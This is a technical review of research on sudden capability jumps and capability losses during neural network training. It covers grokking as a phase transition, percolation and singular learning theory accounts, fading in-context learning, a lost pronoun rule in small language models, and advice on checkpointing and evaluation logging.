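*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) goes beyond analogy and derives a transition mathematically. The network has one hidden layer and learns a cubic function of its input's component along one direction. The order parameter is the alignment between that direction and a hidden neuron's incoming weights. The probability of an alignment Φ is proportional to e^(−d·S(Φ)), where d is the number of inputs. When d is large, almost all neurons have alignments close to the value that minimizes S.

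The shape of S depends on the combination

u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of training examples, N the number of hidden neurons, σ² the strength of the noise in training and σₐ² a setting for the size of the output weights. While u is small, S is lowest at zero alignment, so the neurons ignore the direction they need. At a critical value of about 30, two other minima, near +1 and −1, become equally low. Some neurons then align with the direction while others do not. As the aligned neurons reduce the network's error, they weaken the pressure on the rest to follow, much as forming droplets relieve the pressure of a vapour. The two groups can therefore coexist over a range of u.

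To test the theory, the researchers trained ensembles of 200 networks at several scales, the smallest with 700 hidden neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. As they lowered the noise, the networks began to learn the cubic part of the function at σ² of about 0.18, and the change became sharper at larger scales. These results meet the basic criteria and also show coexistence, but the main experiments did not test for hysteresis.

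The theory is little help in predicting when a jump will occur during training, because it describes networks that have trained until their statistics no longer change. Its control parameters are the amount of data, the noise and the width. Its main approximation also removes the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking. However, Rubin and colleagues found the same alignment of neurons with finite datasets, where the gap exists.

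### Does the transition sharpen with size?

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied a standard series of tests from physics to transformers that learned addition modulo a prime p. They object to the common practice of fitting an S-shaped curve to a single training run and declaring a transition. They treated p as the system size and the fraction f of the p² possible sums used for training as the control parameter. The transformer always had two layers and 128-dimensional representations.

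Their order parameter m measured how far the network's internal representation was concentrated in a few directions. It was the logarithm of the ratio of the variance along the five strongest directions to the variance along all the others. They trained 50 seeds for each of 13 primes and ten values of the fraction f, then repeated the tests with six primes up to 397 and more closely spaced values of f.

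The rise in m became steeper as p grew. To locate a critical value, the researchers computed the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the brackets denote averages over seeds. At a true critical point, this ratio should be about the same for every system size, so curves of U against f for different sizes should cross there. They crossed near f = 0.39 in the first experiment and near 0.42 in the second, where the crossings were also closer together.

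They next examined the variance of m across seeds. The peak of this variance should keep growing with p if the change is a transition, but level off if it is a crossover. A growing curve fitted better than a levelling-off one, by 11.4 points on the Akaike information criterion in the first experiment and 16.8 in the second. Differences above 10 usually count as strong evidence, but the researchers tested only one simple levelling-off curve.

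The type of transition remains unclear. For the two largest primes, U fell below zero, which suggests a first-order transition. But in those cases the m values from the 50 seeds formed a single cluster, whereas a first-order transition should produce two, one for each coexisting state. Bi and colleagues measured the final state of each network and kept its architecture fixed, so they did not test whether the change sharpens over training time or in larger networks.

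Zhao and colleagues found two clusters when they trained the same model with many random seeds, which looks like coexistence. But in most of their experiments model size was the control parameter, so they had no separate measure of size to check whether the range containing both clusters narrows in larger systems.

### Percolation and the spread of connections

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) compare learning to percolation, in which a large connected cluster forms as links are added at random to a network. They trained a small GPT-style model on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. A sentence was valid only if its properties suited its entities, so a man could walk but a telephone could not.

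The model saw only some of the valid pairs and had to infer the others. If the text links both "man" and "lawyer" to "tall", and "man" to "stoic", the model might infer that a lawyer can be stoic too. Such chains reach across a whole class only if there are enough links. Let a class have E entities and K properties, and let p be the chance that a given pair has appeared. An entity then has links to about pK properties, and each of those to about pE entities, so two steps lead to about p²EK other entities. The cluster keeps growing if this number exceeds 1, which gives a critical value of

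p = 1/√(EK).

That corresponds to √(EK) pairs. For a class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties, about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs are enough.

Since new pairs keep appearing throughout training, the theory predicts that the model will start to generalise after a number of steps proportional to √K, so four times as many properties should double the time. In the experiments, the model's ability to pair entities with suitable descriptions followed this prediction. The ability to put scrambled sentences in order also appeared later when there were more properties, but the delay grew as K^1.5, which the researchers could not explain.

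Lubana and colleagues used two order parameters, the share of grammatical sentences and the share with compatible words. Grammar improved within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, the model went from almost never choosing compatible subjects, verbs and objects to almost always doing so. Its scores on unscrambling sentences and on writing sentences with given words jumped soon afterwards. They therefore reserve the word "emergent" for cases where several tasks improve together as the model learns a structure the tasks share.

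Percolation is a continuous transition, so it should produce a change of slope at the critical point rather than a jump. The later improvement in descriptions did begin with one. In theory, the transition should also sharpen as the numbers of entities and properties grow. The researchers tested how its position moved but not whether it sharpened, and they report that the curves kept nearly the same shape. Each result is an average over three seeds, too few to measure whether fluctuations grow near the critical point.

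### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics that relates learning to the shape of the loss around a model's weights. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. The volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero. A direction in which the loss rises as the square of the distance contributes ½ to λ, one in which it rises as the fourth power contributes ¼, and one that does not affect the loss contributes nothing. A model with a low λ is therefore simpler in the sense that many changes to its weights leave its performance intact.

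The theory describes Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. After n examples, it favours the region with the lowest free energy,

F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

where L is the loss per example. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 nats lower than solution A but a λ higher by 10. After 8,000 examples, A is about 19,000 times more probable. The two are equally probable at about 9,100 examples, and by 10,000 B is about 2,700 times more probable. The amount of data acts as a control parameter here, and the switch resembles a first-order transition. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, however, and researchers do not yet know how closely it follows this rule.

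Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of two small transformers. At each checkpoint, they sampled nearby weights that gave a low loss and measured how much higher the loss was on average. They divided training into stages at the points where λ briefly stopped changing, then looked for other changes within each stage:

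| Model | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 3 million weights | 0–900 | Learned which token tends to follow each token |
| | 900–6,500 | Learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| | after 17,000 | No major change found |
| Regression model, 50,000 weights | 0–1,000 | Learned the best guess that ignores the prompt |
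| | 1,000–40,000 | Learned to use the examples in the prompt |
| | 40,000–126,000 | Became worse on unusually large inputs |
| | 126,000–320,000 | Became still more fragile on such inputs |
| | after 320,000 | No major change found |

Other seeds produced similar stages. λ is useful because it can reveal a change without prior knowledge of the mechanism. But the researchers did not show that changes in λ cause changes in ability, and they did not test for a critical value or for sharpening with size. They expect changes to be more gradual in larger models, whereas the physical criterion requires them to be sharper, if model size is the measure of size. λ fell in some stages, including while the previous-token heads began to form. The theory's standard transitions raise λ in exchange for a lower loss, so these stages still lack a full explanation.

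### A claimed transition in a character-level model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claim to have found a transition during training. They trained a model with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds and up to 600 passes over the text (epochs). At various points, they generated text and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training data. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, with a steep increase between epochs 230 and 250, while the loss curves stayed smooth.

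Their main order parameter was the index of dispersion. They split the generated text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. Independent rare events give a value of 1, and more evenly spaced events give a lower value. The index for correct words started near 1 and ended well below it, while the index for incorrect words did the reverse. They interpreted these opposite changes as a reorganisation of the model.

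A rise in accuracy would produce the same exchange. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the number of correct words in a window has a mean of 21q and a variance of 21q(1 − q). The index is therefore 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.05 to 0.90, the index for correct words falls from 0.95 to 0.10 and the index for incorrect words rises from 0.05 to 0.90. Hong and Hong also measured how far the counts departed from a Poisson distribution, the pattern of independent rare events, but that measure depends on q in much the same way, so the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it appears.

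They also found that the model got worse before it improved. The number of different incorrect words peaked near epoch 250 and then fell sharply, and the index for correct words briefly moved back towards 1. They interpret this as barrier crossing, in which a system undergoing a first-order transition may have to pass through unfavourable states to get from one stable state to another. The theory of Rubin and colleagues does contain such barriers, but they are in the probability of different weights, which the number of misspelled words does not measure. The model may also have made more kinds of mistakes because it had started to write longer words, since there are 676 possible two-letter strings and 17,576 three-letter ones.

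Barrier crossing remains possible, but a temporary worsening is not enough to show it. Hong and Hong tested only one model size and left to future work whether the transition sharpens with model size or shows hysteresis. Researchers could test for hysteresis by both increasing and decreasing a setting such as the amount of data, as in experiments that compare destroying a learned rule with restoring it.

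### What the label adds

Bi and colleagues argue that calling a jump a phase transition only describes a curve unless researchers use the term to make a prediction, specifying what grows, what they are measuring and which result would prove them wrong. Lubana and colleagues agree that the purpose of the theory is prediction, but they also defend the analogy as a guide to what to measure. If several tasks improve together, researchers can look for a structure the tasks share, define an order parameter for it, and use that to anticipate jumps in other runs. Rubin and colleagues similarly suggest that a few neurons with unusual weights could be a sign that a network is about to grok.

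Internal changes sometimes precede a jump in capability. Barez and colleagues cite work in which attention circuits for recalling facts formed while a model's factual knowledge was still on a plateau. But as with grokking, researchers nearly always identify these changes after training. Barez and colleagues know of no case where anyone has used λ to predict a transition in advance.

Forecasting when an ability will appear also does not require treating its appearance as a phase transition. Barez and colleagues describe a method that fine-tunes small models on varying amounts of task data and measures how far this moves the point at which an ability appears. The method can use that trend to predict whether the ability will have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Among the studies of language learning, the percolation study has the strongest case for using the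 term "phase transition", because its theory gave a formula for the timing, which the experiments could have shown to be wrong.

### Evidence from larger models

Larger models go through some of the same stages as small ones. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) covers over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. The models' predictions first followed the frequencies of single words, then those of longer and longer sequences, much as in the small model of Hoogland and colleagues. The "phases" in the title are stages that occur in a common order, which is a weaker claim than that a transition occurs at a critical value.

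Measurements of λ in large models are hard to interpret. Researchers have applied the method to models with 6.9 and 9 billion weights, but without an independently identified mechanism to compare the results with. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) made such a comparison in the Pythia model with 1 billion weights. It found that the usual sampling method moved each weight by several times its own size, to settings at which the model no longer made the same predictions. Restricting the sampling more tightly left almost no information about the model.

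They developed a more local measurement and applied it to all 154 checkpoints, using the task of closing nested brackets. They had already identified the relevant circuit by intervening on its components. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in how steeply the loss rose around a component correlated with changes in how much the model depended on that component (median rank correlation 0.51), but most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model.

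The bracket skill developed gradually and reached only 59.5% accuracy, so the study could not show how λ behaves during a sharp jump. The abrupt changes that Baherwani and colleagues found in smaller Pythia models would be better cases to study, but testing whether they sharpen with model size would require checkpoints saved much closer together.

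## Why a real ability can disappear again

Most accounts of abrupt learning explain how models gain abilities, but some models also lose them while training continues on the same kind of data. An ability is outcompeted if the model still has it but another strategy now determines the answer. It is present but no longer expressed if the model still computes the relevant information but doesn't use it in its output. It is erased if no trace of it remains in the output or the internal state, so the model would have to learn it again.

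### In-context learning that fades

The best-understood case of a lost ability is in-context learning, in which a model uses examples in its prompt to do a task without any change in its weights. Singh et al. (2023) first reported that this ability can emerge in transformers and then fade. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in a transformer small enough to analyse part by part. It had only two attention layers, with eight heads each.

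Each training sequence showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a third image whose label the model had to predict. The third image always showed one of the two characters, usually in a different drawing. There were 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each, and every character kept the same label throughout training. The model could therefore either copy the label of the matching character in the prompt, which is in-context learning, or memorise each character's label.

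Both methods give the right answer on such sequences, so training performance does not show which one the model uses. The researchers separated them with four other kinds of sequence:

| Test sequence | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The labels are 0 and 1 instead of the usual ones | In-context learning, since memorised labels are useless |
| The correct label is in the prompt, but next to a different character | Whether the model can use memory to choose between the labels in the prompt |
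| The correct label is not in the prompt | Memory alone |
| The two labels in the prompt have changed places | Which method determines the answer when the two disagree |

In-context learning appeared quickly and at first determined the model's answers when the labels were swapped. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the model used both in-context learning and memorised labels, but relied increasingly on memory. By the end, in-context learning had faded and the model answered with the memorised label.

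The model had learned to look at the labels in the prompt and pick the one it had linked to the character during training. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). When the correct label was in the prompt but next to the wrong character, the model chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. When the correct label was missing from the prompt, the model produced it only 0.08% of the time, even after a run 16 times as long, so it had not simply memorised 12,800 labels.

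### How the two strategies share parts

During in-context learning, previous-token heads in layer 1 added information about each image to the label after it, and induction heads in layer 2 found and copied the label whose image matched the third image. When CIWL took over, the layer-1 heads attended to the label itself instead of the preceding image. The layer-2 heads still found and copied a label, but they now matched the third image to the label's identity.

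The researchers confirmed that the switch took place in layer 1 by mixing weights from different checkpoints of the same run. When they put the final layer-2 weights into every checkpoint, in-context learning still rose and faded at the usual times after the initial flat stretch. When they fixed layer 1 at one checkpoint and let the other weights keep changing, the balance between the strategies did not change.

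The shared second layer also helps explain why in-context learning appeared at all. The researchers trained a model on sequences in which the labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so that only in-context learning could work. When trained from scratch, the model stayed on a long plateau. It learned quickly when it started with layer-2 weights from the end of the ordinary run, even though those weights had by then become part of CIWL.

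Those weights might have retained something from the earlier period of in-context learning, so the researchers repeated the test with a run whose data had only ever allowed CIWL. Its layer-2 weights also helped, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Earlier weights were too undeveloped, and later ones had probably become too specialised.

CIWL can also prevent in-context learning. When Singh and colleagues took early checkpoints from the CIWL-only run and continued training them on the ordinary data, in-context learning appeared briefly and then faded. It never appeared when they started from later checkpoints. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition".

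### A small mathematical model of the takeover

They also built a model of the process with four vectors. The vector a stands for what layer 1 contributes to in-context learning, and d for what it contributes to CIWL. The vectors b and c stand for the parts of layer 2 that both strategies use. Stars mark the target values, and ⊗ is the tensor product, which contains every product of one entry from each vector. The errors of in-context learning and CIWL are

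M₁ = ‖a\* ⊗ b\* ⊗ c\* − a ⊗ b ⊗ c‖² and M₂ = ‖d\* ⊗ b\* ⊗ c\* − d ⊗ b ⊗ c‖²,

and the loss is

L = (M₁ + μ) × M₂ + α‖a ⊗ d‖².

Because the errors are multiplied, reducing either one lowers the loss. Progress on b and c helps both strategies. The constant μ gives CIWL a small long-run advantage, because μM₂ remains even when in-context learning is perfect. The last term penalises large values of a and d together, since layer 1 cannot fully do both jobs. In the simulation, μ and α were both 0.1. The vector d had 160 entries while the others had 20, which made CIWL slower to learn.

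A simplified case shows why one strategy gives way to the other. Suppose b and c have reached their targets, and scale each vector so that its target has length 1:

| What the model has learned | Loss |
|---|---|
| Neither strategy | (1 + 0.1) × 1 + 0 = 1.1 |
| In-context learning only | (0 + 0.1) × 1 + 0 = 0.1 |
| Both | (0 + 0.1) × 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 |
| CIWL only | (1 + 0.1) × 0 + 0 = 0 |

In-context learning appears first because it is quick to learn and removes most of the loss. The remaining loss of 0.1 can still be reduced, so *d* grows. As *d* grows, the last term pushes *a* back towards zero. The loss falls throughout, so the training curve doesn't show that an ability is disappearing.

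The simulation also produced a small, temporary setback in CIWL while in-context learning was forming. Singh and colleagues then went back to the transformer's loss curves and found a similar setback.

In simulations with μ = 0, the faster strategy never disappeared. To test this in a transformer, the researchers had to make in-context learning as accurate as CIWL in the long run, so they put the same drawing in the prompt and in the question. The model no longer had to recognise two drawings as the same character, and in-context learning persisted. The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer with the 2023 set-up, although even without the change, in-context learning faded so slowly in that model that it had not disappeared by the end of the run.

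Whether in-context learning emerges, fades or returns depends on the data and the architecture. With 1,600 characters and five drawings of each, in-context learning never emerged, probably because CIWL formed too quickly. With 12,800 characters, still five drawings of each, and the feed-forward layers that most transformers have, in-context learning faded and then came back. A low score at the last checkpoint may therefore not be permanent.

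### A pronoun rule lost on ordinary text

Singh and colleagues designed their data to allow two complete solutions. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) found that a model trained on ordinary web text lost an ability it had learned. The model had 11.5 million weights and trained for 4,400 steps, or about 290 million tokens. The title adapts "ungrokking", an earlier term for networks losing a general solution when they continue training on too small a dataset.

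The test compared the probabilities the model gave to "she" and "he" as the next word after openings such as "Sue cried because". "He" is more common in the training text, so the model has to use the name to choose correctly. By step 925, it chose "she" on 94% of the test items. By step 3,500, its score was close to zero, although the training text still contained evidence that the pronoun should match the name. On control items such as "Tom cried because", it continued to score 100%.

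A score near zero means that the model now chose "he" almost every time, as it would if it ignored the name and used the more common pronoun. If it had merely become unsure and guessed, it would have scored about 50%.

To follow the change more closely, the researchers measured a log-probability margin. For each prompt x with a girl's name, they computed

ln p(she | x) − ln p(he | x)

and averaged the results. If "she" has a probability of 0.3 and "he" has 0.1, the margin is ln 3, or 1.1 nats. The margin crosses zero when the two words become equally probable. In two runs on web text, this happened at steps 2,800 and 2,900, and accuracy began to collapse at steps 2,800 and 3,000. The learning rate did not start to fall until step 3,080, so cooling cannot have caused the loss. In the third run the margin never reached 0.5 nats, and the researchers' rules excluded it from this comparison.

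The match in timing partly follows from the scoring, because an item counts as correct exactly when its margin is positive. Scoring a choice between two words also exaggerates the size of the change. At the end of the web runs, the average margin was −0.52 nats, which makes "he" only about 1.7 times as probable as "she". The researchers classified all three runs as "unstable" because accuracy was still moving by at least 20 points near the end.

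### How often the training text supports the rule

Li and Sreedhar attribute the loss to the rule's support frequency, which is how often the training text contains examples of the rule. For the pronoun rule, they counted cases in which "she" followed a girl's name within 16 tokens. TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, has 1.67 such cases per 1,000 tokens. The rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, with an average final margin between 2.4 and 3.7 nats, and in none of the nine runs on web text. Changing the amount of unique text did not change that outcome, though one web run ended at 77%, close to the 80% threshold. Four test families with more support, two of them on the choice between "a" and "an", stayed above 80% in the runs on the full web data.

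TinyStories and web text differ in many other ways, so the researchers also edited TinyStories and trained new models on each version. For one set of runs, they changed "an" to "a" before vowels in an increasing share of cases:

| Share of cases changed | Correct cases per incorrect case | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.4 | 96% |
| 50% | 0.92 | 67% |
| 67% | 0.47 | 49% |
| 75% | 0.32 | 29% |
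| 90% | 0.11 | 13% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Each figure is an average over three seeds. Scores on unrelated rules stayed within 5 points of their original level. When two thirds of the cases were changed, the rule emerged and then collapsed, much as the pronoun rule did on web text. The rule never emerged when all of the cases were changed.

Changing "she" to "he" after girls' names had a similar effect. The final margin was +3.68 nats on the original text, +0.27 with 44% of cases changed, −0.38 with 65% changed and −2.99 with all cases changed. The 65% edit also damaged performance on "a" and "an" in two of the three runs, so the researchers did not count that result as evidence about the pronoun rule.

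### Attempts to bring the rule back

The researchers then tried to restore the pronoun rule on web text by adding sentences with "she" after girls' names and "he" after boys' names. They tested four amounts, the largest with three times the support frequency of TinyStories. None of the 12 runs recovered the rule while also passing the control test. The margin rose to +0.16 nats when the added support matched TinyStories, but was −0.28 nats at three times that amount. At the matching amount, "she" was 3,565 times as common as "he" for the names in the added sentences, compared with 7.9 times for the tested names in TinyStories.

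In these runs, about a third of the added sentences came after the point of collapse, so Li and Sreedhar also tried putting them all into the first 2,400 steps. That failed too, and one run scored 100% while the extra sentences were being added, then fell back to 66%. Adding all the sentences after step 2,800 did not restore the rule either.

Li and Sreedhar conclude that the same kind of edit can easily destroy a rule but cannot restore it. However, the destructive edit altered sentences about the names used in the test, while the edit meant to restore the rule added sentences with other names, to avoid teaching the model the answers. The second edit could therefore work only if the model generalised from one set of names to another. A more even comparison would change "he" to "she" after the tested names in the web text itself.

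The researchers registered 42 predictions before seeing the relevant data. Of these, 22 came true, 12 failed, and eight could not be scored because a measurement or control did not work. Four of the failures concerned the restorations, and two others came from a theory that the rules with the lowest ratio of supporting to competing evidence would be lost. On web text, one of the "a" or "an" rules had a lower ratio than the pronoun rule but survived. The counting program was partly at fault, since it recognised only single-token names and so found no cases for girls' names in the web text.

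The researchers had also expected the "a" or "an" rule to survive with half the cases changed. Support frequency clearly matters, but nobody can yet use it to predict exactly where a rule will be lost.

### What remained inside the model

Li and Sreedhar call the loss a displacement because, they argue, a preference for "he" took over while the model could still handle pronouns in general. The control items support part of this account by ruling out a breakdown of the whole construction. But a model whose pronoun rule had been erased would also default to "he", so it would give the same answers.

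Evidence from inside the model weakly suggests that the rule itself deteriorated, rather than staying intact and being outweighed by the preference for "he". The researchers tested whether a simple classifier could tell the gender of the name from the model's last layer, at the position where it predicts the pronoun. At the end of training, the classifier was right 96% of the time in the TinyStories runs but only 56% in the web runs. The 56% figure is only weak evidence that the web models lost this information when they stopped following the rule, because the classifier was right just 50% to 64% of the time even while they were following it.

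The researchers also copied the outputs of individual components from the peak of a run into its final checkpoint. No single component restored more than 38% of the lost margin. In the opposite direction, copying the output of one late-layer component from the final checkpoint into the peak reproduced at least half of the fall. The model had therefore not just switched off one component that still worked.

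### Losses in larger models

The same pronoun test gave a similar result on public checkpoints trained by other groups. In five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, the rule emerged early. The smaller models then lost it, with the deepest fall at 70 million, while those with 410 million or more kept it. Final performance tended to rise with model size, as predicted (rank correlation 0.894), but the fall in the 70-million-weight model missed the predicted depth by 0.008. Li and Sreedhar did not edit the training data of any of these models, so they have not shown that support frequency caused these losses.

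*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports another loss in Pythia-70M. The model's induction score, which measures how strongly its best induction head attends to the token it should copy, reached 0.93 early in training but had dropped to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. Howe doesn't propose a mechanism. Because the score tracks only the strongest head, it would also drop if copying became spread across several heads. Measuring how well the model still copies would show whether it had lost the ability.

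The largest model in these studies to show a loss is Pythia-6.9B. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked it which of two numbers was smaller and compared the probabilities of the two answers. Accuracy rose to about 75% between steps 128 and 2,000 but ended at 45%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The test had 2,000 questions, so sampling noise cannot explain such a large fall.

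The study is mainly about the readout, the matrix that turns a model's last hidden state into a score for every token. If h is the hidden state and wᵥ is the row of the matrix for token v, the score is h · wᵥ. Between two checkpoints it changes by

Δh · wᵥ + h · Δwᵥ + Δh · Δwᵥ,

so a different answer can come from a change in the hidden state, the readout or both. To find out what the hidden state contains, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes h as its input.

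This method worked well on subject-verb agreement. A probe of Pythia-6.9B's hidden state could tell whether the subject was singular or plural with 60% accuracy before training and 93% at step 512. At step 512, the model still chose the right verb only 50% of the time. By step 2,000, both scores were 100%. Early in training, a sudden rise in a test score can therefore come from the readout starting to use information that the hidden state already contains.

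The number question gave less clear evidence of an ability that the model no longer expresses. At the final checkpoint the probe scored 100% while the model scored 45%, but the probe had already scored 86% at step 0, before the model had learned anything. The same numbers appeared in many pairs, so the probe could learn the size of each one from its token. He and colleagues therefore say that the result does not show that the model encodes the comparison. Applying a readout from an intermediate checkpoint to the final hidden states raised accuracy to 66%, so the readout may account for some of the loss.

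It is also unclear whether the model could compare numbers when its score peaked. A model that simply favoured small numbers would do well on "Which is smaller" and badly on "Which is greater". Comparing the model's scores on the two questions at the same checkpoint would show whether it was doing this. At the end of training it scored 63% on "greater", which would fit a slight preference for large numbers.

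A readout can also be abnormal at a single checkpoint. He et al. took Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 47,000 and decoded them with readouts from later checkpoints. The loss was 2.50 nats with the readout from step 102,000, 5.55 with the one from step 116,000 and 2.95 with the one from step 130,000. A score that dropped only at step 116,000 would therefore be poor evidence that the model had lost an ability.

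The evidence on mechanisms thus comes mostly from very small models. The only loss among the billion-weight models is on the number question, where even the original ability is in doubt. Larger models kept the pronoun rule, but they might still lose rules that are much rarer in their training data. The losses whose timing is known were also slower than a spike at a single checkpoint, and the pronoun rule lasted for about 40% of the run before it began to collapse.

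### Collapse after grokking

Networks that have grokked can lose their general solution if training continues long enough. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from only 1,000 images, without weight decay. Accuracy on new images began to rise rapidly after about 100,000 steps, peaked at about 1 million and had collapsed by 10 million, while accuracy on the training images stayed perfect. A transformer trained on modular addition showed a similar collapse.

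Accuracy on digits fell only to about 50%, well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, although Prakash and Martin describe the collapse as a return to chance. With weight decay, accuracy fell very slightly.

They link the collapse to what they call correlation traps. To detect these, they randomly rearrange the entries of a weight matrix and look for eigenvalues far larger than a random matrix should have. They found no traps at the peak, but by 10 million steps the first layer had an average of 7.5 without weight decay and 2 with it. Traps also appeared in the network whose accuracy hardly fell, so their presence does not mean that there has been a large drop in accuracy. Martin also develops WeightWatcher, the software that detects the traps, so a test by another group would be useful.

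The network trained on 200 images per step and went through its 1,000 images about 2 million times, so the experiment is more relevant to small models trained for a very long time on the same data than to language-model pretraining.

### Why another study found no reversals

Baherwani and colleagues saw no reversals in their four simple tasks, although they tested Pythia models at sizes where Li and Sreedhar saw the pronoun rule collapse. The two findings are compatible, partly because the tasks differ. Copying repeated strings keeps helping a model predict ordinary text, and no single wrong answer is common enough to replace the correct one. To follow the pronoun rule, however, a model had to overcome a general preference for "he".

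The studies also used different measures. Baherwani and colleagues checked whether the correct token was the most probable one, usually on a single prompt. That token's probability could fall from 0.9 to 0.4 without changing the result, as long as every other token stayed below 0.4. Pythia-70M could therefore still give the right answer with a weaker induction head.

Their definition of success could also hide lost abilities. They counted a model as having acquired an ability only if it gave the correct answer at the final checkpoint, and then searched backwards for the jump. They report that the assumption of no reversals held when they checked it. But unless that check included the models that failed at the end, they would count a model that gained an ability and later lost it as never having had it.

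### How to tell the kinds of loss apart

If an ability depends on a cue, such as the name "Sue", researchers can test whether the cue still affects the output. Suppose the margin, the log-probability of "she" minus that of "he", is −0.5 nats after "Sue" and −2.0 after "Tom". The model chooses "he" both times, but the name still shifts the margin by 1.5 nats, so the model still applies the rule and a general preference for "he" outweighs it. If the margin is −1.0 after both names, the name no longer affects it. A probe or a readout from another checkpoint can then help show whether the hidden state still contains the information.

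| Kind of loss | Does the cue still affect the output? | Can a probe or another readout recover the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcompeted | Yes, but too weakly to determine the answer | Usually |
| Present but no longer expressed | Hardly or not at all | Yes, much better than before training |
| Erased | No | No better than before training |

The 86% score on the number question shows why the comparison with an untrained model is essential. Even a large improvement over that baseline proves only that the information is available, not that the model ever used it. Copying components from the peak checkpoint into the later one gives stronger evidence. If replacing one component restores the old answer, the rest of the mechanism must still be intact.

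An ability that is at first only outcompeted can later be erased. In the experiment on handwritten characters, in-context learning was outcompeted when CIWL first took over. The model relied on its memory when the two strategies disagreed, but it could still learn from the prompt when the labels were 0 and 1. Later it failed that test too, because the heads in layer 1 no longer linked each label to the image before it. A researcher who tested only the final checkpoint would have seen that the ability was erased, but not the competition that led to its loss.

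## How to set up a run and judge a spike

Most checks on a jump depend on records that nobody can recreate after training. A developer who kept only total scores and a few widely spaced checkpoints may be unable to tell whether a spike came from leaked test questions or from a real ability that the model later lost. Developers therefore have to decide what to save before the run starts.

### Which checkpoints to keep

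Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints in each run of 1 billion tokens. They saved two before the first million tokens, then one every million up to 10 million, one every 10 million up to 100 million, and one every 100 million after that. This schedule suits abilities that form early, such as copying. But the later checkpoints are a tenth of the run apart, so a short spike there would probably fall between two of them.

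If a spike lasts 10,000 steps, evenly spaced checkpoints must be at most 10,000 steps apart to guarantee that one falls within it, and at most 5,000 steps apart to guarantee two. At a spacing of 20,000 steps, the chance that a checkpoint falls within the spike is one half.

Storage limits how many checkpoints a developer can keep. For a model with 7 billion weights, the weights alone take about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Adam's two running averages and a more precise copy of the weights add about 84 gigabytes, but training can't resume properly without them. One compromise is to save a complete checkpoint every 20,000 steps and the weights alone every 1,000 steps, deleting the weights-only copies after 60,000 steps unless a test has shown something unusual. In a run of a million steps, this takes about 6 terabytes. It also makes sense to save a complete checkpoint just before any planned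 change in the learning rate, batch size or data, so that a second run can start from there without the change.

### What to log, and which questions to hold back

The developer should save the model's full answer, the grade and the log-probability of the correct answer for every question at every checkpoint. Multiple-choice tests also need the log-probability of each wrong option, in both letter and cloze formats. For a test of 1,319 written answers, these records take up a few megabytes per checkpoint, which is negligible next to the weights. The training log should record the learning rate, the gradient norm and the exact order of the data.

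*ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) provides intermediate checkpoints of a model with 7 billion weights, along with its training code, data, logs and evaluation software. Outsiders can use such records to narrow down the causes of a jump. The learning rate for most weights was constant during general pretraining, so a drop in that rate could not explain a jump during that phase. A jump at about 1 trillion tokens would be harder to interpret, because at that point the team stopped ordering general text from simple to complex and increased the share of code and mathematics.

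A twin benchmark works best if its questions predate training and stay offline. It should match the original in difficulty and answer format, and nobody should use it to choose training data. It should also have enough questions to show whether a rise on the original carried over. With 1,000 questions and scores around 30%, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of at most about 2 points, which is small enough to detect a 12-point rise.

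### A fixed criterion for "the ability has appeared"

The developer also needs to decide in advance what counts as having the ability. For copying, Howe required the model to gain at least 2 nats from having seen a sequence before, at two consecutive evaluations.

Howe first used a relative criterion, half of each run's maximum, and it failed twice. If the gain from copying rises from 0 to 8 nats early in training and stays there, the threshold is 4 nats, which the model passes during the rise. But one faulty measurement of 20 nats late in the run would raise the threshold to 10, and the ability would then seem to appear at the faulty measurement. The maximum is also unknown until the run ends, and a model that peaks at 3% counts as acquiring the ability at 1.5%. The criterion would also miss a spike in a run that goes from 31% to 43% and back to 33%, because half the maximum is 21.5%, which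 is below the starting score.

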